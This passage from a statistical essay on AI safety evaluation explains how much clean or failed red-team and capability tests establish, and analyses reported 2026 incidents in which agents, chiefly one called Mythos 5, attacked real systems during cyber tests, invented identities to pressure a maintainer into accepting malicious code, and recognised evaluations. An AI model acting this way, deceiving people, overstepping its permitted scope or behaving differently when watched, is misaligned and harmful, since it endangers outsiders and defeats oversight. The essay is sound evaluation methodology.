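For n = 1,000 this is (13.82 − 7.49)/13.82, or 0.46, so BF01 is only 2.2. The table adds two other spreads. Jeffreys' own spread for an unknown rate gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. The other suits an evaluator who already knows that the rate is at most 1 in 100.

| Clean trials | Equal weights, 0 to 1 | Jeffreys' spread | Equal weights, 0 to 0.01 | Even in log p |
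|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5.7 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 101 | 18 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 56 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,001 | 177 | 100 | 3.4 |

The differences come from how much weight each spread puts on rates too small for the test to detect. Pick any small rate c and let w be the weight on rates below it. Each of those rates gives the clean sheet a probability of at least (1 − c)ⁿ, so

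BF01 ≤ 1 / [w(1 − c)ⁿ]

If c is far below 1/n, the term (1 − c)ⁿ is close to 1 and the cap is about 1/w, which is the earlier limit on dilution written for BF01. The spread that is even in log p has a third of its weight below 1 in 10,000, so 1,000 clean trials cannot give a BF01 above 3.3. More trials can detect lower failure rates, which raises the cap, but slowly. With this spread, a BF01 of 10 takes about 165,000 clean trials.

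The BF01 also depends on the lower end of the spread. If the spread extends down to one in a billion, the BF01 for 1,000 trials without a failure falls from 2.2 to 1.6, and it approaches 1 as the lower end approaches zero. No feasible test can distinguish a failure rate of zero from a very low one, so an evaluator who takes very low rates seriously will learn little from a test with no failures about whether the failure ever occurs.

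### A limit on the rate

For most decisions, it is enough to know that the rate is low. A clean sheet is much better evidence for that claim. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for medical readers in 1983. For 1,000 clean trials the limit is 0.3 per cent. At any higher rate, a clean sheet would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

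That describes the test, and does not by itself make it 95 per cent probable that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. A probability for the rate requires a spread of weight over the possible rates. With equal weights from 0 to 1, the probability that the rate is below a limit L after n clean trials is 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹, which gives nearly the same answer as the rule of three. *First time seeing a rare event*, a short article on John D. Cook's site, calls the rule robust because frequentist and Bayesian statistics both lead to it. Spreads with more weight on low rates give lower limits. With the spread that is even in log p, the rate is below 0.08 per cent with 95 per cent probability.

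So the spread that gave the weakest evidence for absence gives the tightest limit. With that spread, 1,000 clean trials favour a rate below 3 in 1,000 over a higher one by about 350 to 1, while favouring absence over presence by only 2.2 to 1. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, draws the same distinction: a finite run can justify the claim that p is below a chosen limit ε, but not that p is zero. To hold the chance of a false claim to α, the run must satisfy

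n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − ε)

A limit of 1 in 1,000 with α = 0.05 therefore takes 2,995 clean trials.

### The next thousand uses

A low rate may still produce failures if there are many uses. The probability that the next m uses are clean, given n clean trials, is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ over the spread divided by the average of (1 − p)ⁿ. With equal weights from 0 to 1, these averages are 1/(n + m + 1) and 1/(n + 1), so the forecast is

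(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 clean trials, the next use has a 99.9 per cent chance of being clean. The chance that every use is clean is 91 per cent over the next 100 uses, 50 per cent over the next 1,000 and 9 per cent over the next 10,000. A clean test therefore gives about even odds that the same number of later uses will all be clean. A popular AI system can handle far more requests in a day than any evaluator tried before its release.

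Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied this reasoning to software that controls aircraft, trains and industrial plants. If the software has run for t₀ hours without failure, and the assessor starts with equal weight on all failure rates per hour, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). Regulators commonly required fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure would first have to see the software run that long without failing, which is about 114,000 years. The requirement was not excessive, since it still leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

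Littlewood and Strigini conceded that the flat prior was unrealistic, since engineers usually have some reason to trust their software. They therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the software had an even chance of surviving another million. In one of their examples, the test raised that probability only from 46 to 50 per cent, so almost all the confidence came from the prior.

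A good record with earlier products cannot establish that a new one meets a requirement of one failure in a billion hours. If a development method has succeeded in ten out of ten projects, the same formula with m = 1 gives the next project an 11 in 12 chance of success. That is far too low for such a requirement, and it holds only if the new project resembles the old ones.

In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message still held. They objected to readers who credited them with a universal limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, below which no claim was credible. The claim a test can support depends on the system and on how much evidence the assessor can feasibly collect.

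### Conservative Bayesian inference

When the result depends so heavily on the prior, an assessor should be careful about what goes into it. Few people can defend a complete probability distribution over failure rates, but many can defend a single statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below this target". Conservative Bayesian inference constrains the prior only with statements of this kind. Among all the priors consistent with them, it uses the one least favourable to the claim.

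Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) apply the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for one-hundredth of that rate, and its engineers are 90 per cent confident before road testing that they have achieved it. The method gives the number of miles the car must then drive without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

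The least favourable spread puts 90 per cent of its weight exactly at the company's target and the other 10 per cent just above the human rate. This reduces the problem to comparing two fixed rates. The prior odds are 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the road test needs a likelihood ratio of only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles. If the engineers start with 10 per cent confidence, the required ratio is 171, which takes 476 million miles. The rule of three, which a well-known RAND study used for the same question, gives 275 million.

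The strong prior reduces the testing needed by about 200 million miles, but only if the 90 per cent confidence is justified. It also prevents the company from claiming a rate below the target, however much it tests, because what the engineers said is consistent with the whole 90 per cent probability lying exactly at the target.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method to forecasts. With a uniform prior on the failure probability from 0 to 1, about 4,600 failure-free uses give a 99 per cent chance that the next 46 will also be failure-free. They then fix only the prior's weight below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior with those three weights requires almost 47,000 failure-free uses for the same forecast. The uniform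 prior requires about a tenth as many because of its exact shape, which an assessor could rarely defend.

They also discuss software that may have no fault at all. Suppose an assessor gives a 50 per cent probability that there is no fault and assumes nothing about the failure rate if there is one. After 1,000 clean uses, the probability that the next 1,000 will also be clean is at least 83 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the uniform spread, which gave no separate weight to the absence of a fault. For the next million uses, that minimum falls to 50.2 per cent, so the clean uses add practically nothing to the assessor's original belief. The failure rate that produces this minimum is about 8 in a million, which 1,000 trials would almost never reveal.

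### How many prompts a red-team test needs

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke an AI model into harmful output. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, works out how much a clean sheet from such a test can show. Kaur compares two fixed rates, an elevated rate pᵤ and an acceptable rate that is usually half of it. The likelihood ratio from n clean prompts favours the acceptable rate by a factor of

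[(1 − pᵤ/2) / (1 − pᵤ)]ⁿ

Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. Zero failures is the result that most favors the acceptable rate, so the formula gives the ceiling in that direction. Rescoring or regrouping the same answers cannot raise it. Solving the formula for n gives the number of independent prompts needed for a given ceiling.

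| Change in odds towards the acceptable rate | Elevated rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The change in the odds that an evaluator should demand depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds are even before the test, Kaur's rule requires the odds to change by a factor of 100.

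The eight published test suites that Kaur reviewed have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520. Finding no failures on AdvBench changes the odds by a factor of about 14 if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, but by only 1.03 if it is 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that such suites are adequate for common harms and far too small for rare ones. The preprint also rejects the view that safety benchmarks are worthless.

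These figures assume two fixed rates, but nobody who suspects a dangerous behaviour knows its rate. When the elevated hypothesis is composite, the Bayes factor can be higher or lower. Since (1 − p)ⁿ falls as p rises, a result with no failures is even less likely at rates above the elevated one. Kaur's factor is therefore a minimum for any spread that never goes below the elevated rate. If the alternative to a rate of 1 in 200 is a spread from 1 in 100 to 1, uniform in log p, 458 prompts without a failure favour the acceptable rate by about 250 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

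The minimum no longer applies when the alternative includes lower rates. For example, 46,049 clean prompts change the odds tenfold between a rate of 1 in 10,000 and half that rate, but against the spread from one in a million to 1 they give a BF01 of only 5.4 for absence. Kaur's table shows how large a test must be to distinguish a rate from half that rate, not to establish that a behaviour never occurs. A test too small for Kaur's comparison can still be informative. As the preprint points out, 520 clean prompts put an upper limit of 0.57 per cent on the rate.

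### Negative findings from tests that were too small

Evaluators often report that a model lacks a dangerous capability because it failed every attempt. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats such a report as a claim that the success rate is below a stated threshold. The paper derives the exact test for this claim and applies it to published evaluation data. Several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims that accompanied them.

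The power of a test is its chance of supporting a claim when the claim is true. Some tests have no power. Suppose the claim is that a model's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the evaluator runs 300 trials. A model that fails at exactly that rate has a 74 per cent chance of producing no failures, so even a result with no failures could not support the claim at the usual 5 per cent level. For a threshold of 1 in 100, a run of 299 trials without a failure is just enough. But a model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than required, would still fail at least once in those trials about a quarter of the time.

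Testing for several capabilities requires more clean trials for each one. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi recommend adjustments such as the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of claims. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 in 100, each capability needs 528 clean trials instead of 299. They also propose checking the likelihood ratio after every trial and stopping once it is decisive, which reduces the average number of trials by up to 40 per cent when the capability is absent.

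A finding from an underpowered test may still be correct, but it is a mistake to cite it as evidence that the failure rate is lower than the test could detect.

### Trials that are not independent

All these sample sizes are numbers of independent trials, but the trials in a test suite are rarely independent. Authors often write a few templates and produce many variants of each. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the rest, so the later refusals add little information.

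Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect,

1 + (c − 1)ρ

where c is the number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur notes that even a correlation of 0.1 is costly: the design effect is 1.9 with clusters of ten and 3.4 with clusters of 25. A suite of 1,000 prompts in 40 clusters of 25 then counts as about 294 independent prompts, and the rule of three gives a limit of 1.0 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

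The design effect is an approximation for variances, and Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly when the dependence matters. One standard model lets the failure rate vary between clusters according to a beta distribution. For the same 40 clusters, it gives a limit of about 0.6 per cent. The design-effect correction gave too high a limit in this case, but ignoring the clusters would have understated the limit by half. If every prompt in a cluster always gave the same result, there would be only 40 trials and the limit would be 7 per cent.

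*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and estimated how many separate groups each test suite contained. In the security tests studied, the usual practice of counting every prompt overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 180 independent samples.

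Asking the same question repeatedly creates clusters too. In its 2023 model card for Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but gave the count only by prompt. Kaur points out that readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, although responses are what users receive.

Running each task only once has the opposite weakness, because it can miss damage that occurs on only some runs. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports tests of AI agents in which damage varied from run to run. The most capable model caused irreversible damage on only one of 20 tasks, and a single run of that task missed it 84 per cent of the time. It would take 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent. Many runs of safe tasks would not have helped. An evaluator has to decide whether to estimate the failure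 rate on one task, which requires repeated runs, or across a population of tasks, which requires new tasks.

### From the test to real use

Even a very large set of independent trials provides evidence only about the conditions tested. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. By 2011, cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, and they observed that other doubts then became more important, such as whether the test equipment and the method for judging the results could be trusted.

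Kaur states the problem mathematically. Suppose a model misbehaves only on one kind of request, which is almost absent from the test but common in use. The test will probably show no failures, while the failure rate in use can be close to 1. Without an assumption that links test conditions to use, a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

The link between the test and actual use can be quite weak and still be useful. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, and 1,000 trials without a failure imply a limit of 3 per cent. If the evaluator can say only that 99 per cent of use resembles the test, the other 1 per cent could fail every time, so the limit stays above 1 per cent however many trials there are.

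Kaur compared the prompts in two public test suites to 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows that the suites do not represent ordinary use. Their designers meant them to represent deliberate attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check whether they do.

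AI models raise a difficulty that aircraft software did not, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5 per cent. Yet spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0 per cent with Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent with Opus 4.6. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

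Reading a model's internal activity does not yet solve this. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to add a § sign to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They tried three families of methods for reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the sign would appear. Recognition also varied between tests. In one set of runs, the model marked 99.7 per cent of questions from a multiple-choice exam but only 5.0 per cent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a red-team suite.

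Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. They also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who made similar changes to the reasoning of open models and found at most small effects on the models' answers.

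A Bayes factor can include uncertainty about whether the model recognises the test. Suppose that a model with the dangerous behaviour has a 10 per cent chance of recognising every trial and behaving well throughout. The alternative then gives a result with no failures a probability of at least 0.1, so BF01 for absence cannot exceed 10. The same cap applied to rates too small for the test to detect, but more trials could raise it by detecting lower rates. When the cap comes from recognition, only a better disguised test, or evidence that recognition does not affect the behaviour, can raise it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

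## What one or a few observed failures establish

Suppose the agent in the earlier example switches off its monitoring software once in 1,000 tasks. If the rate of this behaviour were exactly zero, the probability of seeing it even once would also be zero. One failure therefore refutes the claim that the agent never does this, however plausible the claim was beforehand and however many clean trials surround the failure. The Bayes factor against absence is infinite for any alternative that gave the result some probability. (This assumes that the evaluator never mistakes harmless behaviour for a failure, an assumption dropped below.)

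An evaluator learns much less about how often the behaviour occurs. The simplest estimate of the rate rises from zero to 1 in 1,000, but many other rates remain plausible. *First time seeing a rare event* calculates that, with a Jeffreys prior, a 95 per cent interval after one occurrence in N trials runs from about 0.1/N to 4.7/N. For 1,000 tasks, that is from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 210. The upper end is only about one and a half times the 3/N limit for an agent with no failures in N tasks. The upper limit is therefore much lower for an agent that failed once in 1,000 tasks than for one that had no failures in 100.

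### One failure in 1,000 trials

Suppose the developer had decided in advance that a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 was acceptable. At that rate, a test of 1,000 trials produces exactly one failure 9 per cent of the time. The table compares this rate with three alternatives, for one, two and three failures.

| Failures in 1,000 | BF10, exactly 1 in 1,000 | BF10, even in log p from 1 in 10,000 to 1 | BF10, equal weights from 0 to 1 |
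|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 41 | 12 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 407 | 240 | 6.6 |

The first alternative makes a failure ten times as probable as the acceptable rate does, which multiplies the Bayes factor by 10. It also makes each clean trial slightly less probable, so the 999 clean trials together multiply the Bayes factor by 0.41. The product is 4.1. No other single rate fits one failure in 1,000 trials better, so an alternative that spreads its probability over a range of rates cannot give a BF10 above 4.1.

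The second alternative gives equal weight to every tenfold range of rates above the acceptable one. A single failure is more probable at rates up to about 3.7 in 1,000 than at the acceptable rate, but those rates get only 39 per cent of the weight. The rest goes to rates that would usually have produced several failures, and often hundreds. These two effects almost cancel, so BF10 is 1.1.

If all failure rates from 0 to 1 get equal weight, every count of failures from 0 to 1,000 has a probability of 1/1,001. At the acceptable rate, one failure has a probability of 9 per cent, so the data favour that rate over the equal weighting by about 91 to 1. One failure is remarkably few under the equal weighting, under which the average is 500. A developer could not honestly cite the 91 to 1 as evidence that the agent meets the requirement, because the same data favour a rate of 1 in 1,000 over the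 acceptable rate by 4 to 1.

Dilution can also weaken the null. If "acceptable" means any rate up to 1 in 10,000, with equal weight on each, most acceptable rates make a failure less probable than a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 does. The BF10 for a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 is then 7.9, up from 4.1 when the null is exactly 1 in 10,000.

A second or third failure removes most of the difference between the columns, as long as the failures do not all come from variants of one prompt.

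### When a clean sheet is stronger evidence than a failure

One failure outweighs any number of successes when the question is whether the behaviour ever occurs, but it may not when the question is how often. Kaur compares failures and successes using the same elevated and acceptable rates as before, written here as p and rp.

A clean sheet in n trials favours the acceptable rate, with a log Bayes factor of about np(1 − r). A single failure adds ln(1/r) in the other direction, because a failure is 1/r times as probable at the elevated rate. The two results are equally strong evidence when np(1 − r) is half of ln(1/r), which gives Kaur's crossing rate:

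p = ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and a halved rate, observing no failures and observing one failure are equally strong evidence when the elevated rate is 1.33 in 1,000. Observing no failures is stronger evidence if the elevated rate is higher than that, and observing one failure is stronger if it is lower. Converting Kaur's figures from bits into Bayes factors gives the following.

| Elevated rate | Clean sheet in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
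|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 for the acceptable rate | 6.8 for the acceptable rate |
| 5 in 1,000 | 3.7 for the acceptable rate | 1.8 for the acceptable rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 for the elevated rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 for the acceptable rate | 1.9 for the elevated rate |

In the first two rows, even the failure favours the acceptable rate. In 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 1 in 100 predicts about five failures and the acceptable rate predicts between two and three, so a single failure is more likely under the acceptable rate. One failure favours neither rate when the elevated rate is exactly twice the crossing rate, or 2.67 in 1,000.

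At low rates, the failure is the stronger result, but it is still not strong evidence. Its Bayes factor cannot exceed 2 here because the hypothesized rates differ only by a factor of 2. In the developer's example they differed by a factor of 10, so a single failure on the first trial could have given a BF10 of up to 10.

### Reports that could be wrong

Evaluators usually have a report of a failure rather than a perfect observation of one. Let ε be the probability that a study would produce such a report although the behaviour is absent. The probability of the report if the behaviour is present cannot exceed 1, so

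BF10 ≤ 1/ε

The infinite Bayes factor is the special case in which ε is zero. If a study has a 1 in 20 chance of falsely reporting a failure, its report of one cannot have a Bayes factor above 20, however shocking the failure.

Kaur uses the same ratio for a reproduced finding that a model can produce a harmful output, and warns against comparing the result with the small Bayes factor from a study with no observed failures. The reproduced finding is evidence about whether the model can produce the output at all, while the study with no failures was evidence about the failure rate.

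The value of ε applies to the whole study and can be much larger than the error rate on one trial. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers. In 1,000 independent trials, the chance of at least one false flag is 63 per cent, so a report of "at least one failure" has a Bayes factor of at most 1.6. This cap rises to about 10 if the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, and to about 100 if it wrongly flags 1 in 100,000.

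When a grader makes errors, a single flag can be evidence that the behaviour is absent. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 trials and the behaviour, when present, also occurs in 1 in 1,000, then 1,000 trials should produce two flags on average if the behaviour is present and one if it is absent. A single flag then gives a BF10 of 0.74, slightly in favour of absence. Ten flags would be strong evidence of presence, but only if the evaluator knows the false-flag rate and the errors are independent. They may not be independent, because a grader that misreads one answer will probably misread all answers of that kind.

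### Jaynes on telepathy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes explained in *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003) why enormous odds against chance did not convince him of telepathy. His example was the experiments with Mrs Stewart, which Lindley also used. Chance cannot explain her results. Telepathy would make them quite likely, but so would cheating, faulty record-keeping or an unnoticed signal between the people in the room, and Jaynes thought such explanations far more plausible than telepathy before seeing any data.

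Write T for telepathy and D for error or deception. Then

p(T | data) / p(D | data) = [p(T) / p(D)] × [p(data | T) / p(data | D)]

If both explanations predict the data equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds between them never change. Suppose telepathy has a prior probability of one in a million, and error or deception one in a thousand. Once the data have made chance untenable, the probability of error or deception is 99.9 per cent and that of telepathy is 0.1 per cent. The probability of telepathy has risen a thousandfold, the most that the 1/ε cap allows when ε is one in a thousand. More trials under the same conditions would not raise it further.

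More extreme data can make a sceptic more confident that something went wrong. The sceptic will still accept evidence that error or deception would not also predict, such as success under controls that rule out cheating, so this is not prejudice against the result. The suspicion was reasonable in this case, because in 1978 Betty Markwick published evidence that Samuel Soal, who ran the experiments with Mrs Stewart, had manipulated the records of an earlier series with another subject.

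### False flags, faulty tests and selected transcripts

Jaynes's argument applies to AI evaluations, although the behaviour under test is less far-fetched than telepathy. Error usually has a much higher prior probability there than one in a thousand, and the likely errors are more ordinary than fraud.

Automated searches produce many false leads. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. To look for more, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed, but the search found no other incident of similar severity. A flag from the initial scan was therefore almost no evidence of a serious incident.

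Searches also miss failures. An earlier search at Anthropic overlooked the transcripts that contained the fourth incident. Anthropic also tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning and found it would have missed the most serious incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. When a search can miss failures, finding none is weaker evidence that they are rare. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate doubles.

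A misconfigured test can produce a real event with a misleading explanation. In all four incidents, Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic first described the events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly referred to the real internet as a simulation. After closer study, the company withdrew that account and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

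The new account relied on an experiment that could distinguish between the explanations. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, from points in its transcript and changed the evidence it had seen. If the model had simply been mistaken about where it was, clearer signs that it was on the real internet should have made it stop. Those signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

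A transcript selected from many has the same weakness as a grader's flag. If each harmless transcript has a small chance of looking alarming, a large enough search will find one that does. Readers need to know how many transcripts were searched and how many of those gave the model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, but dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts does not give a failure rate, because most of them showed no sign of an internet connection.

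Reading the transcript reduces ε directly. If a grader falsely flags 1 in 10,000 answers, and a careful reader catches 99 of every 100 false flags while keeping the real ones, the cap for a study of 1,000 trials rises from about 10 to about 1,000. But a reader can't always tell why the model acted, as the monitor's mistake shows.

Replication reduces ε only if the same error is unlikely to recur. Two reports with separate causes of error, each with an ε of 0.1, have a joint cap of 100 on the Bayes factor, but running the same grader twice on the same answer leaves the cap at 10. By Kaur's definition, an independent replication starts again from the beginning with a different operator or seed and no shared state, so a hundred probes sent by one expert, each adapted to the previous answer, count as one trial.

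Replication also helps estimate the rate, including how typical a good outcome was. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. When the company resampled the run, the model continued attacking in most of the other trajectories, so it may have stopped by chance.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a case that raises most of these questions. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents based on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks, known as cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

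In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unconnected with the test. It invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the change. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

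AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive by giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the wider internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. AISI doubts that the prompt fully explains the behaviour, because some agents acted the same way when they had the instructions they needed.

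The case is very strong evidence that the behaviour can occur. GitHub, which hosts the project, confirmed that some of the actions broke its rules, and a real maintainer received the code, so a false report is very unlikely. The incident refutes any assumption that a model with alignment training will never attack outsiders unless asked.

The rate is harder to establish, partly because it depends on what counts as a trial. The run is a better unit than the action, since AISI traced most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent. If an agent sends five files to the same people as part of one plan, those are not five independent failures. AISI's figures give the following counts by run.

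| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Across all runs, the rate is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 15 per cent. This pooled rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, so it does not describe any single model. For Mythos 5 alone, the rate is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 36 per cent.

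Even that interval is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, so a failure in one run could make another more likely. If this dependence halved the effective number of runs, the interval would be about 40 per cent wider. The estimate also averages over two ranges and over runs with and without the faulty prompt.

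Comparing 17 actions with 2 exaggerates the evidence that Mythos 5 behaves worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hacker News points out that AISI did not present the figures as a comparison, and that matching test conditions were not established. Even with matching conditions and independent runs, 9 in 43 runs against 1 in 35 gives a BF10 of only 3.2 for different rates over a shared one, with equal weights on all rates. The clean runs of the other five models are also weak evidence, because they average about nine per model, and nine clean runs are compatible with rates up to 28 per cent.

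Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Anthropic later compared models more directly by replaying the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. This is good evidence that the models differ at that point. The 83 per cent is not the rate in a fresh run, because a fresh run may never reach that point.

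### What the incident shows about the model

The software developer Willison (2026) found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. If he is right that nearly any capable model would act this way under those conditions, the incident is little evidence about Mythos 5, since it would be likely whether the model was well-behaved or reckless.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, tested one innocent explanation, that the model believed the maintainer was part of the exercise. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited its summary of its earlier work, adding signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. A simulator supplied the responses, so the attacks reached nobody. After about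 four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it attacked in every sample. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples, with an interval of 3 to 31 per cent for the attack rate.

Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. If the attacks were honest mistakes, we would expect far fewer of them in those situations, so the experiment is strong evidence against that explanation. It also gives Willison's view some support.

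The replays have their own weakness, because a model that calls its surroundings simulated in a replay is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left out GPT-6 Astra because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it more often recognised a possible alignment test. They still recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence of an alignment failure, since some models also describe their surroundings as simulated in real use.

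### What it shows about ordinary use

AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts. Public users do not get the configuration it tested, and few ask an agent to spend hours trying to break into a network with open internet access and no filters. A 21 per cent rate per run under those conditions could correspond to a very low rate in ordinary use. Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own incidents, and found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three main incidents.

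Those arguments are reasons to expect a lower rate, but neither organisation has measured it. Some private uses resemble the test more closely than public use does. AISI warns of harm from capable agents working inside research organisations or with privileged access, where the usual safeguards may be absent. Estimating the rate in any of these settings requires runs from that setting, with monitoring that would detect the behaviour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has scanned about 40,000 of its past transcripts for similar behaviour, but those transcripts also come from evaluations.

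## Judging a claimed capability from a small evaluation

Suppose an AI agent repairs a faulty program in all five attempts. Its developer might claim that the agent can do this kind of work at all, that it beats an existing tool, that it is more than 90 per cent reliable, or that it is better than a competitor's agent. The five successes establish the first claim but are almost no evidence for the last.

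### Four claims from five successes

The table gives the Bayes factor for each claim, computed with equal weights on all success rates from 0 to 1. The existing tool has a known success rate of 25 per cent, and the competitor's agent succeeded in three of five attempts.

| Claim | Rival hypothesis | Bayes factor for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can do the task | Its rate is exactly zero | Infinite |
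| Its rate differs from the tool's | Its rate is exactly 25% | 171 |
| It is more than 90% reliable | Its rate is 90% or lower | 7.9 |
| Its rate differs from the competitor's | Both agents have the same rate | 1.4 |

The first row mirrors the result for failures. One success rules out a success rate of zero, unless the grader could have been wrong. The second row is nearly as clear, because a tool with a 25 per cent success rate would succeed every time in only about one in a thousand sets of five attempts.

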